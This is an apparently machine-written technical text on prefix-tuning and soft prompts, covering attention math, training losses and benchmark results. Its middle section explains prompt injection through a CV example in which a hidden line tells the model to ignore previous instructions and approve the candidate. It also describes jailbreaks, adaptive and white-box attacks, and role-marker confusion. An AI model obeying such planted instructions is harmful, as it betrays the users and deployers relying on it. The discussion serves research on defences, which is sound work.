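# Prefix-tuning and soft prompts: steering a frozen language model, and whether the steering holds under adversarial input

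## What a frozen model reads, and who can write into it

Prefix-tuning and soft prompts are two ways of steering a large language model without changing it. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and that ordinary use doesn't change. A model is called frozen when its weights are kept fixed. Both methods train a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), here called a learned prefix, and place it ahead of whatever text the model processes. A soft prompt's vectors enter only at the bottom of the network, where the words of a written prompt would enter, while in prefix-tuning they enter at every layer.

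The more familiar way to steer a frozen model is a system prompt, which gives instructions in ordinary text that the deployer puts before the conversation. A learned prefix does a similar job from the same position. In both cases, the model also processes text from other people, some of whom want it to behave differently. Whether the steering holds depends on how the model combines the start of its input with everything that follows.

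### Why steer a frozen model at all

Around 2020, the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task and adjusts every weight. Each task then needs its own full-size copy of the model. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) argues that storing and serving all those copies becomes impractical as models grow. A single frozen model could serve every task if something small in the input selected the task.

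People first steered frozen models by adding a sentence to the input. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field's move from fine-tuning to prompting. In one of its examples, a person finds the emotion in the message "I missed the bus today" by adding "I felt so" and letting the model supply the next word. Writing such prompts by hand takes time and experience, and even experienced people miss the best ones, so researchers automated the search. Some mined Wikipedia for phrases that commonly link a question's subject to its answer. Others paraphrased a starting prompt many times and kept the version that scored best. Others chose the prompt's tokens using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output.

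All of these prompts still consisted of words, but humans don't need to be able to read a prompt. The model represents each word as a vector, and most vectors of the same length correspond to no word. Continuous prompts can use any of these vectors, treating them as free parameters that gradient descent adjusts on examples of the task. Prefix-tuning, by Li and Liang, and the simpler soft prompt of Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant both date from 2021.

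Soft prompts were attractive at the time because written prompts had clear limits. According to Lester and Constant, GPT-3 with a written prompt scored 5 points lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than a fine-tuned model 800 times smaller. A written prompt had room for fewer than 50 examples, while a soft prompt could condense thousands or millions. (Inputs have since grown enormously, so the limit of 50 matters little now.) Soft prompts also take little storage. Five vectors, about 20 thousand numbers, steered a model with 11 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, they take up about 40 kilobytes per task, compared with 22 gigabytes for a fine-tuned copy.

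### From four words to the fifth

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), uses the example input "Thanks for all the". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. That number identifies a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, an embedding has 4,096 entries. The model also needs to encode word order, and the simplest design does this by adding a second vector for the token's position.

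The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so a system prompt or a learned prefix can affect the text after it only through attention.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads. One head computes

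$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that reaches the layer at position $i$. The frozen weight matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ turn each position's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To score position $j$ for position $i$, where $j$ is at most $i$, the layer takes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ (multiply the entries pairwise, then add), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in Llama 2 7B. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this architecture, includes the division because long vectors tend to give large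 dot products, which leave almost no gradient to train on.

The exponentials and the division make up the softmax, which turns the scores into positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the values under those weights. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones.

Suppose that at the word "the" a head's scores for the four positions are 2, 1, 0 and 0 (the numbers are invented). The softmax then gives the first word, "Thanks", 61% of the weight. If we add another word in front with a score of 2, and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "Thanks" drops to 38%, because the weights must add up to 100%.

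Each of the 32 heads in a Llama 2 7B layer has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. Another matrix combines their outputs, and the layer adds the result to the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "the" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "fish", appends it to the input and runs the next step.

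### The KV cache

Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of earlier positions never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache doesn't include old queries because the formula uses only the current position's query, along with the keys and values of all positions so far (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which fills the cache. It then generates one token at a time, adding one key and one value per head each time.

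The cache takes up a lot of memory. For each token, Llama 2 7B stores a key and a value in each of the 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Every key and value has 128 entries of two bytes, so each token takes 524,288 bytes. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) gives a matching figure of about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens. Newer models let several query heads share one set of keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts Llama-3-8B at 0.13 MB per token, a quarter as much, though the total still grows in proportion to length. Serving systems therefore often compute the cache of a common system prompt once and reuse it across requests.

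A system prompt's stored keys and values can be reused only because later text cannot alter them. A user who wants to override the prompt can still draw attention weight away from it and contribute other values. The attention formula also does not depend on where a key or value came from, so whoever runs the model can put vectors into the cache that no text would produce, as prefix-tuning does.

### One sequence, several writers

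Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", although it looks like a series of messages from distinct speakers. In the guide's example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two into one string, with special marker tokens to show where the system text, the user's text and the model's reply each begin. Without the last marker, the model may continue the user's message.

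The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Two models built from the same base can use different markers, and some models have no slot for a system prompt. Gemma 2 is one of these, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran its Gemma 2 conversations without one. Retrieved web pages, emails, the results of software tools and the model's own output all go into the same sequence.

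Everyone who writes into the sequence therefore competes for the same attention. At each position, the softmax in each head distributes a total weight of exactly 1, so more weight on a retrieved document leaves less for the rest of the sequence, including the system prompt. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tried sigmoid weights, which are computed separately for each position, because competition between positions makes little sense for some tasks. Weight is only a rough guide to influence, since a position with a small weight and a large value vector can still change the output. But a system prompt or learned prefix that gets almost no weight in any head can have very little effect. The term "competing context" below refers to text that pulls the model away from the behaviour the prompt or prefix is meant to produce.

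Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, and the markers are supposed to show which role each passage belongs to, but models may rely on them less than intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a passage's role from a model's internal vectors. They used identical web text wrapped in the markers of five roles, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers' effect. In a short conversation about gardening with the correct markers, the classifiers scored the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning. The score was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text.

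In gpt-oss-20b, the style of the text mattered far more than its label, and other models showed the same pattern. The gardening test is a single conversation, and a classifier's output on internal vectors is indirect evidence about behaviour. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that markers act as a barrier.

### Stray instructions, hostile users and drift

Databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Software engineers prevent this by sending commands and data separately. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have an equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token and make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model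 to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the document telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the model processes for an honest user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct" for instructions that come from the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind, as do the chapters that follow.

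In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, a pupil might pose as the teacher and ask for a sample answer from a homework tutor trained not to write graded essays. Unlike the recruiter in the CV case, the pupil would not want a defence, and can keep rewording the request until something works.

A system prompt can also fail during a long conversation without anyone attacking it. Suppose the pirate chatbot spends forty messages helping someone with a tax form. The user writes in plain English, and a few of the chatbot's replies slip into it too. Those replies stay in the sequence as examples of how the assistant talks, along with one early sentence about pirates, and the forty-first answer may come out in plain English as well.

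Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If a model reads 100 doctored CVs and approves 7 because of the hidden line, the ASR is 7%. The rate depends heavily on which attempts it includes. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results for different defences are not necessarily comparable, because they kept each defence's original tests.

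The attack success rate (ASR) depends even more on whether the attacker knows the defence. Static attacks are fixed in advance, typically as a published list of prompts that worked on some earlier model. Adaptive attacks are developed against the particular defence and revised over repeated attempts. A low ASR on a static list shows that a defence handles that list, but an adaptive attacker might still achieve a higher one. Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a few days of computation can break it.

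Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because attack strings found on open models can carry over to closed ones, according to NIST. White-box access is a particular problem for learned prefixes. The deployer trains the prefix using gradients computed through the frozen model, and an attacker with the same weights can use gradients to search for input that counteracts it.

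## How a soft prompt or prefix is trained

A developer trains a prefix by ordinary gradient descent on an unusually small set of numbers. This requires examples of the desired behaviour, a frozen model whose gradients can be computed, and a loss, which is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the target.

### One training step

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer messages into "refund", "repair" and "other", and its staff have already sorted a few thousand. To train a soft prompt on those messages, a developer would do the following:

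1. Choose a length $p$, say 20 vectors.
2. Initialise the vectors. One option is to copy the embeddings of the three labels and fill the other 17 places with the embeddings of common words.
3. Take a message, such as "The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back", look up its embeddings as usual, and put the 20 vectors in front of them.
4. Run the frozen model on the combined sequence.
5. Compute the loss from the probability of the right answer. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61.
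6. Send the gradient back through the model to find out how each entry of the 20 vectors affects the loss.
7. Change each of those entries slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and change nothing else.

The last step is

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}$$

where $P$ is the matrix of trained vectors, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. Afterwards the model might give "refund" a probability of 0.25, which brings the loss down to 1.39. The developer then repeats the procedure with other messages, usually in batches. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each. Some recent runs are far shorter: Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained several of their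 soft prompts with 200 updates of 64 examples.

In a chat model, the vectors also need a place among the role markers. Zhang and colleagues put them inside the system message, before any text.

The loss is computed at the top of the network, so the gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach a soft prompt at the input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) contrasts this with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to the weight matrices in every layer, so its nearest trained parameters are one layer away from the loss. The paper calls the soft prompt a weaker lever for optimisation because all its trainable parameters are at the input. Prefix-tuning is better placed than a soft prompt because it also has trained parameters, its keys and values, in every layer.

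Freezing the weights saves only some of the training time, because gradients must still be backpropagated through the whole model. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) reports 0.2 hours for one pass through 22,000 examples, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning. The saving in storage is much larger.

### Counting the parameters

A soft prompt has one vector per position, each as long as an embedding. A prefix has a key and a value per position in every layer. The numbers of trained parameters are therefore

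$$N_{\text{soft}} = p \times d, \qquad N_{\text{prefix}} = 2 \times n_{\text{layers}} \times p \times d_{kv}$$

where $d$ is the length of an embedding and $d_{kv}$ is the combined length of the keys that one layer stores for one position. In older models $d_{kv}$ equals $d$. For a model with 32 layers, $d = 4096$ and $p = 20$, the soft prompt has 81,920 parameters and the prefix has 5,242,880, which is 64 times as many. The gap narrows in newer models, where query heads share keys and values:

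| Model | Layers | $d$ | $d_{kv}$ | Soft prompt, $p=20$ | Prefix, $p=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 81,920 | 5,242,880 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 | 1,310,720 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 2,880 | 512 | 57,600 | 491,520 |

At two bytes per number, the Llama 2 soft prompt takes about 164 kilobytes on disk and the prefix about 10.5 megabytes. While the model is running, they take up the same amount of memory in the KV cache, because the frozen layers turn the soft prompt's 20 vectors into keys and values that fill 20 positions, just as a trained prefix does.

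Running the model once on any soft prompt and saving the cached keys and values converts it into a prefix. The reverse is usually impossible, because for most sets of keys and values, there are no 20 input vectors from which the frozen layers would compute them. Prefix-tuning can therefore express more than a soft prompt of the same length.

### Three losses

The simplest loss rewards the model for giving a known answer a high probability. For an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$, it is

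$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}(P) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t}\right)$$

$\theta$ is the frozen weights, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, not those in the customer's message. This loss suits tasks where good answers already exist, even if nobody has written down the rule behind them. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), for instance, trains a separate soft prompt for each quality that human annotators had rated in a set of dialogues. The answers can also come from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues collected responses from one and kept those that passed an automatic check.

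Sometimes the developer already has a text that works, such as a long system prompt or a manual, and wants a few vectors to have the same effect. The frozen model can then be its own teacher. The developer runs it once with the text $c$ in its input and once with the vectors instead, and trains the vectors until the two sets of predictions agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(P) = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid P, x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

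The KL divergence between two distributions, $D_{\text{KL}}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_v a(v)\log\frac{a(v)}{b(v)}$, is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so at each position the vectors are trained on the target probability of every possible next token, whereas the likelihood loss uses only one target token. Before KL losses were used to train prefixes, *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used one at the token level to train a written context into a model's weights, which made the input up to 11 times shorter.

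The extra information helps. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes to stand in for long documents (a later chapter compares the two). On a translation test, prefixes trained with the KL loss scored 33.5 for overlap with a reference translation, while those trained on the same conversations with the likelihood loss scored 24.9.

A third kind of loss needs only comparisons. Someone looks at two answers to the same input and marks one, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. A common form is direct preference optimisation, which for a learned prefix becomes

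$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(P) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid P,x)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid P,x)}{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much the vectors have raised or lowered the probability of an answer compared with the frozen model alone. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls as the vectors raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Fine-tuning with this loss normally requires a second, unchanged copy of the model to compute the denominators, but here the developer can run the same model without the prefix. Preference losses suit qualities such as tact, where people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one.

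A related approach replaces the comparisons with a score. The model writes answers using the vectors, another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, compared this with other losses while training soft prompts of 100 vectors to make small models safer. They used a guard model, a second program that replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. Training on the guard's score alone left the model's usefulness intact but barely improved its safety on a separate set of harmful requests. The KL loss, with a model and its guard together as the teacher, improved safety substantially, but scores fell from 68.9 to 67.7 on a test of following instructions and from 52.5 to 45.1 on school mathematics. A loss based on total variation, another measure of the distance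 between distributions, gave similar results.

Plain next-token prediction on the training text did worst in that comparison. The instruction-following score dropped to 42.7 and mathematics to 19.3, which Alfarra and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Similarly, when Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a prefix to predict a document's raw text, the model could reproduce the document almost perfectly but was poor at answering other questions about it. Training a prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a badly trained prefix can still make the output much worse while it is attached.

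None of these losses has a term for competing context. If no training example contains text that pushes the model toward different behavior, training doesn't prepare the vectors for it. The contents of the examples can matter even without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues trained each soft prompt alone but wanted to use several in a row, so they placed 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text before the soft prompt in half of the training examples. With everything else unchanged, this raised the average score of four combined prompts from 64.5 to 66.6.

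### Prefix-tuning on GPT-2 and BART

Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning on table-to-text and summarisation. In table-to-text, the model turns a small table of facts into a sentence, so that "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" becomes "Starbucks serves coffee." For this they used two sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and three datasets of 22,000 to 82,000 examples each. For summarisation they used BART, a model from the same period, and 225,000 BBC news articles.

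The smaller GPT-2 has 24 layers, with keys and values of length 1,024, so a prefix of five positions contains $2 \times 24 \times 5 \times 1024 = 245{,}760$ numbers. That is about 0.07% of the model's 345 million parameters, which rounds to the "0.1%" that made the method well known. With a prefix of this size, prefix-tuning scored 69.7 BLEU on a dataset of restaurant descriptions, and fine-tuning scored 68.2. BLEU measures the overlap of words and phrases with human-written references. On the largest dataset the two methods were nearly equal, at 46.4 and 46.2.

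On the remaining dataset, WebNLG, the difference was much bigger, with prefix-tuning scoring 55.1 and fine-tuning 46.5. Fine-tuning was slightly ahead on subjects that appeared in the training data, but on subjects that didn't, it scored 27.7 and prefix-tuning scored 45.6. With the larger GPT-2, prefix-tuning's lead on these unfamiliar subjects was under five points, so part of the effect may be a weakness of fine-tuning a small model. Prefix-tuning also did better by 2.9 points on average when there were only 50 to 500 training examples.

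Prefix-tuning did less well on summarisation. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, it scored 35.05 with 0.1% of the parameters and 36.05 with 2%, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggest that the longer inputs, the larger dataset and the harder task could each explain the weaker result.

They had trouble training the prefix directly. Results depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, so they trained a smaller matrix $P'$ and a feedforward network that expands each of its rows to full size:

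$$P[i,:] = \text{MLP}\left(P'[i,:]\right)$$

The rows of $P'$ had 512 entries for table-to-text and 800 for summarisation. After training, the developer computes $P$ once, saves it and discards the network. Later work suggests this network is often unnecessary. *P-Tuning v2* (2021) found that it helped on only some datasets, and Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the keys and values directly after choosing a good initialisation.

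Li and Liang also tried restricting or moving the trained vectors. When they trained only the embeddings, which makes the method a soft prompt, the score on restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors and to 48.1 with one. When they kept trained vectors in every layer but put them between the table and the sentence, the score fell less, to between 66.7 and 67.9. Vectors in that position can affect how the model writes the sentence, but the causal mask prevents them from affecting how it processes the table.

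### Soft prompts and model size

Lester and colleagues, working at Google at the same time, found that how well soft prompts perform depends on the size of the model. They trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks on five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. In small models, soft prompts did much worse than fine-tuning. The gap shrank with every increase in size, and at 11 billion parameters soft prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. The larger of Li and Liang's GPT-2 models had 774 million parameters, so their poor result for embeddings alone doesn't contradict this finding.

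T5 had learned to fill gaps in text marked by special tokens, and soft prompts worked poorly on the original model. Several of the middle sizes scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid label. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before freezing it. Today's chat models learn to continue text from the start, so they shouldn't need this extra training.

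To close the gap with fine-tuning, *P-Tuning v2* instead put trained vectors in every layer, as prefix-tuning does. With models from 330 million to 10 billion parameters, it matched fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, including ones that label each word in a sentence, where earlier soft prompts had failed.

Lester and colleagues also checked whether a soft prompt works on material unlike its training data. They trained a soft prompt and a fine-tuned model on questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested both on other sources without further training. On questions from school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. The other differences were small. The soft prompt led by 0.4 to 1.2 points on biomedical papers, exams and one set of Wikipedia questions, and trailed by 1.2 on film plots and 1.8 on another Wikipedia set. In a second test, they trained both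 to spot duplicate questions on Quora, then had them judge whether two sentences from the news meant the same thing. The soft prompt was right 76.3% of the time and the fine-tuned model 73.1%. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the two were about equal.

Their explanation is that a frozen model can't overfit by overwriting what it has learned about language, which fits Li and Liang's results on unfamiliar subjects. The evidence reasonably supports a modest advantage, but the headline figure comes from a single dataset on which repeated runs varied by about three points. These tests changed the topic but not the task, and none of the inputs contained instructions that conflicted with the soft prompt.

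### Starting values and length

A developer can start training a soft prompt or prefix from random numbers or from real words. To start a soft prompt from words, the developer copies their embeddings, and the copies then change freely during training. For a prefix, the developer runs the words through the frozen model and copies the resulting keys and values.

Starting from real words usually works better than starting from random values. Li and Liang found that random values gave low and erratic scores when data was scarce. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random values. Lester and colleagues found that the embeddings of the answer labels worked best in smaller models, while the choice made no difference at 11 billion parameters. The starting point can still matter in large models, however.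 In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, Llama models with billions of parameters correctly answered 29.9% of questions about medical records with a random start, 51.3% with the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% with those of the document's own opening. DefensiveTokens, which are soft prompts trained to resist prompt injection, showed the opposite pattern and are discussed in a later chapter.

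In the six models that Zhang and colleagues examined, between 84% and 100% of the trained vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other. In five of the six, the vectors had nevertheless moved a long way from that token, so the nearest token is weak evidence of what a vector has learned.

The best length depends on the task. In Li and Liang's experiments, scores rose as the prefix grew to about 10 positions for table-to-text and about 200 for summarisation, then fell slightly. Prefixes longer than this fitted the training data better but the test data worse, a sign of overfitting. *P-Tuning v2* did best with fewer than 20 positions on simple classification and around 100 on tasks that label every word. Lester and colleagues gained little from using more than 20 vectors at any model size, and their largest model performed well with one.

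Harder skills seem to need more vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts to reproduce a model's gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and an automatic checker scores its answers. Two vectors recovered 51% of the gain, 8 recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90% and 256 recovered 93%, but 512 recovered only 88%. These figures come from the best checkpoints of single runs, so the small differences from 32 vectors upward may be noise, but the steep rise before that is unlikely to be.

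### Where prefix methods stand in 2026

Most developers who adapt a model today use LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the standard method and labels both prefix-tuning and soft prompts "niche". *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that prompt and prefix methods don't directly adapt the feedforward layers, where many researchers think models store facts. The next chapter explains a further limit that comes from attention. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the guide to a widely used software library, still recommends trying learned prompts first when a written prompt already solves the task, and moving to methods such as LoRA if the learned prompts don't perform well enough.

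Prefix methods do win some comparisons. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples and tested it in other languages, where prefix-tuning beat a LoRA of similar size by up to 4 to 6%. LoRA users often choose larger sizes, so the result is more about efficiency than the best available score.

The strongest recent case for soft prompts comes from Zhang and colleagues (November 2026). They ran 23 tests in mathematics, programming and multi-step agent tasks, using models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each test they froze a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, then trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on the answers the same model gave after reinforcement learning. The soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning in 22 of the 23 tests. One frozen model solved 24.9%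 of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With the soft prompt it solved 45.7%, slightly more than the 44.1% it solved after reinforcement learning.

Some of the percentages make the method look better than it is. In one case the soft prompt "recovered" 200% of an improvement that was only 2.6 points, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same tests they report. In the one direct comparison, a LoRA of about the same size did about as well, recovering 95.7% against the soft prompt's 96.1%. Soft prompts had a clearer advantage in serving many customers at once. With 32 requests running together, each with its own adaptation, they produced 2.4 times as much text per second as LoRA, because they only lengthen the input slightly, while LoRA adds work in every layer for every token.

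Soft prompts can also serve as temporary teachers. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trains one for each task with the likelihood loss, trains the model's weights to imitate the prompted versions of the model, and then discards the soft prompts. Zhang and colleagues also rely on a teacher, since each of their soft prompts learned from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

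## How a prefix changes attention, and why longer input weakens it

A learned prefix gives each attention head extra keys and values. The head's output is then exactly a weighted average of what it would have produced without the prefix and a vector that comes from the prefix alone. The prefix's weight in this average tends to shrink as the rest of the input gets longer.

### The formula for one head

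Suppose a prefix gives a head $p$ extra keys $k'_1, \dots, k'_p$ and values $v'_1, \dots, v'_p$. Everything else in the sequence counts as content, including any system prompt and the model's own reply so far. For the token at position $i$, the head scores prefix keys and content keys with the same query $q_i$. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score, its raw weight:

$$r_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad r'_{im} = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k'_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

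Let $C_i = \sum_{j \le i} r_{ij}$ be the total raw weight of the content and $S_i = \sum_m r'_{im}$ the total for the prefix. Without a prefix, the head's output is $o_i = \sum_j r_{ij} v_j / C_i$. With one, the softmax divides by the larger total:

$$o_i^{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\sum_j r_{ij} v_j + \sum_m r'_{im} v'_m}{C_i + S_i}$$

In the numerator, the content's sum equals $C_i\, o_i$. The prefix's sum equals $S_i\, \bar v_i$, where $\bar v_i = \sum_m r'_{im} v'_m / S_i$ is the average of the prefix values, weighted by how much attention each one gets. Substituting both gives

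$$o_i^{\text{prefix}} = (1-\alpha_i)\, o_i + \alpha_i\, \bar v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{S_i}{S_i + C_i}$$

The prefix share $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the head's attention that falls on the prefix. In the first chapter's example, the raw weights of "Thanks for all the" add up to 12.1, and an extra word with a score of 2 has a raw weight of 7.4. If that extra word is a prefix of one vector, $\alpha$ is 7.4 / (12.1 + 7.4), or 0.38. The new output is 62% of the old output plus 38% of the prefix's value.

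He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this formula to compare prefix-tuning with other ways of adapting a frozen model. LoRA adds its change to what the model computes, at a constant scale. A prefix can only add to the head's output by displacing part of it, because the weights on the prefix's contribution and the original output sum to 1. Even a useless prefix displaces a little, since the softmax gives every key some positive weight. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists prefix-tuning among the methods that do not start from the unmodified model, whereas LoRA normally does.

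*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula for soft prompts, using image models in which the trained vectors also attend to the content. In a language model, the causal mask prevents this, so the formula for a soft prompt is the same as for a prefix. A written system prompt at the start of the sequence also has a share $\alpha$ of the attention in every head.

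The definition of $\alpha$ in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a misprint that leaves only the prefix's raw weights in the denominator. Taken literally, it would make the share 1 for every input, and the content would have no effect. The paper's formula for the full output has the correct denominator, and its argument treats $\alpha$ as varying with length, so the misprint affects nothing else in the paper.

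### Content tokens keep their relative weights

The new denominator also rescales the attention that each content token gets. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ without the prefix, the weight with it is

$$a_{ij}^{\text{prefix}} = (1-\alpha_i)\, a_{ij}$$

A prefix reduces the attention on every content token by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. In the example of the recruiter whose model reads a CV with a hidden line of instructions, one head might put 50% of its attention on the hidden line and 10% on the candidate's work history. A prefix that takes 40% of the head's attention reduces these to 30% and 6%, which is still five to one. The prefix can add a value that pushes the output against the hidden instructions, but it can't make this head attend to the work history instead of the hidden line.

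Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) pointed out this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Fine-tuning doesn't have the limit, because it changes the query and key matrices and so can rearrange a head's attention in any way those matrices allow. Petrov, Torr and Bibi checked the limit on one head in the first layer of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, using a one-vector prefix and a sentence about a sports tournament. When they rescaled the attention on the content to sum to 1, it matched the attention of the model without the prefix. This result follows from the algebra, so one head is enough to show that real software behaves as the formula predicts.

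The prefix's own contribution has limits too. With one vector, $\bar v_i$ is always that vector's value, and the input can change only how much of it the head adds. With ten vectors, $\bar v_i$ can be any mixture of ten values, and the query determines the mixture. In practice the mixture may vary much less. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors on GPT-2 to recognise emotions and recorded how the attention was distributed among the ten. In the first layer the distribution hardly changed between inputs, so the ten vectors acted like one. In the third layer, the attention to three of the ten varied a good deal.

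They suggest this happens because each vector's key attracts attention while its value sets the direction of the change, and training has to compromise between the two. This explanation makes sense when a single trained vector produces both the key and the value, but it is less convincing when a developer trains them separately, because adjusting one then doesn't change the other.

### What changes in later layers

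The fixed ratio holds for given inputs to a layer. The first layer's inputs are the embeddings of the content, which a prefix can't alter. Later layers receive the output of earlier ones, which the prefix has already shifted, so the queries and keys computed from it shift too.

Petrov and colleagues worked through the simplest case, two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $\mu$ be the value of a one-vector prefix in the first layer, and let $H$ be the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. If the share $\alpha$ is about the same at every position, the second layer's score for token $j$ at position $i$ is proportional to

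$$\alpha^2 \mu^\top H \mu \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\, o_i^\top H \mu \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\, \mu^\top H o_j \;+\; (1-\alpha)^2\, o_i^\top H o_j$$

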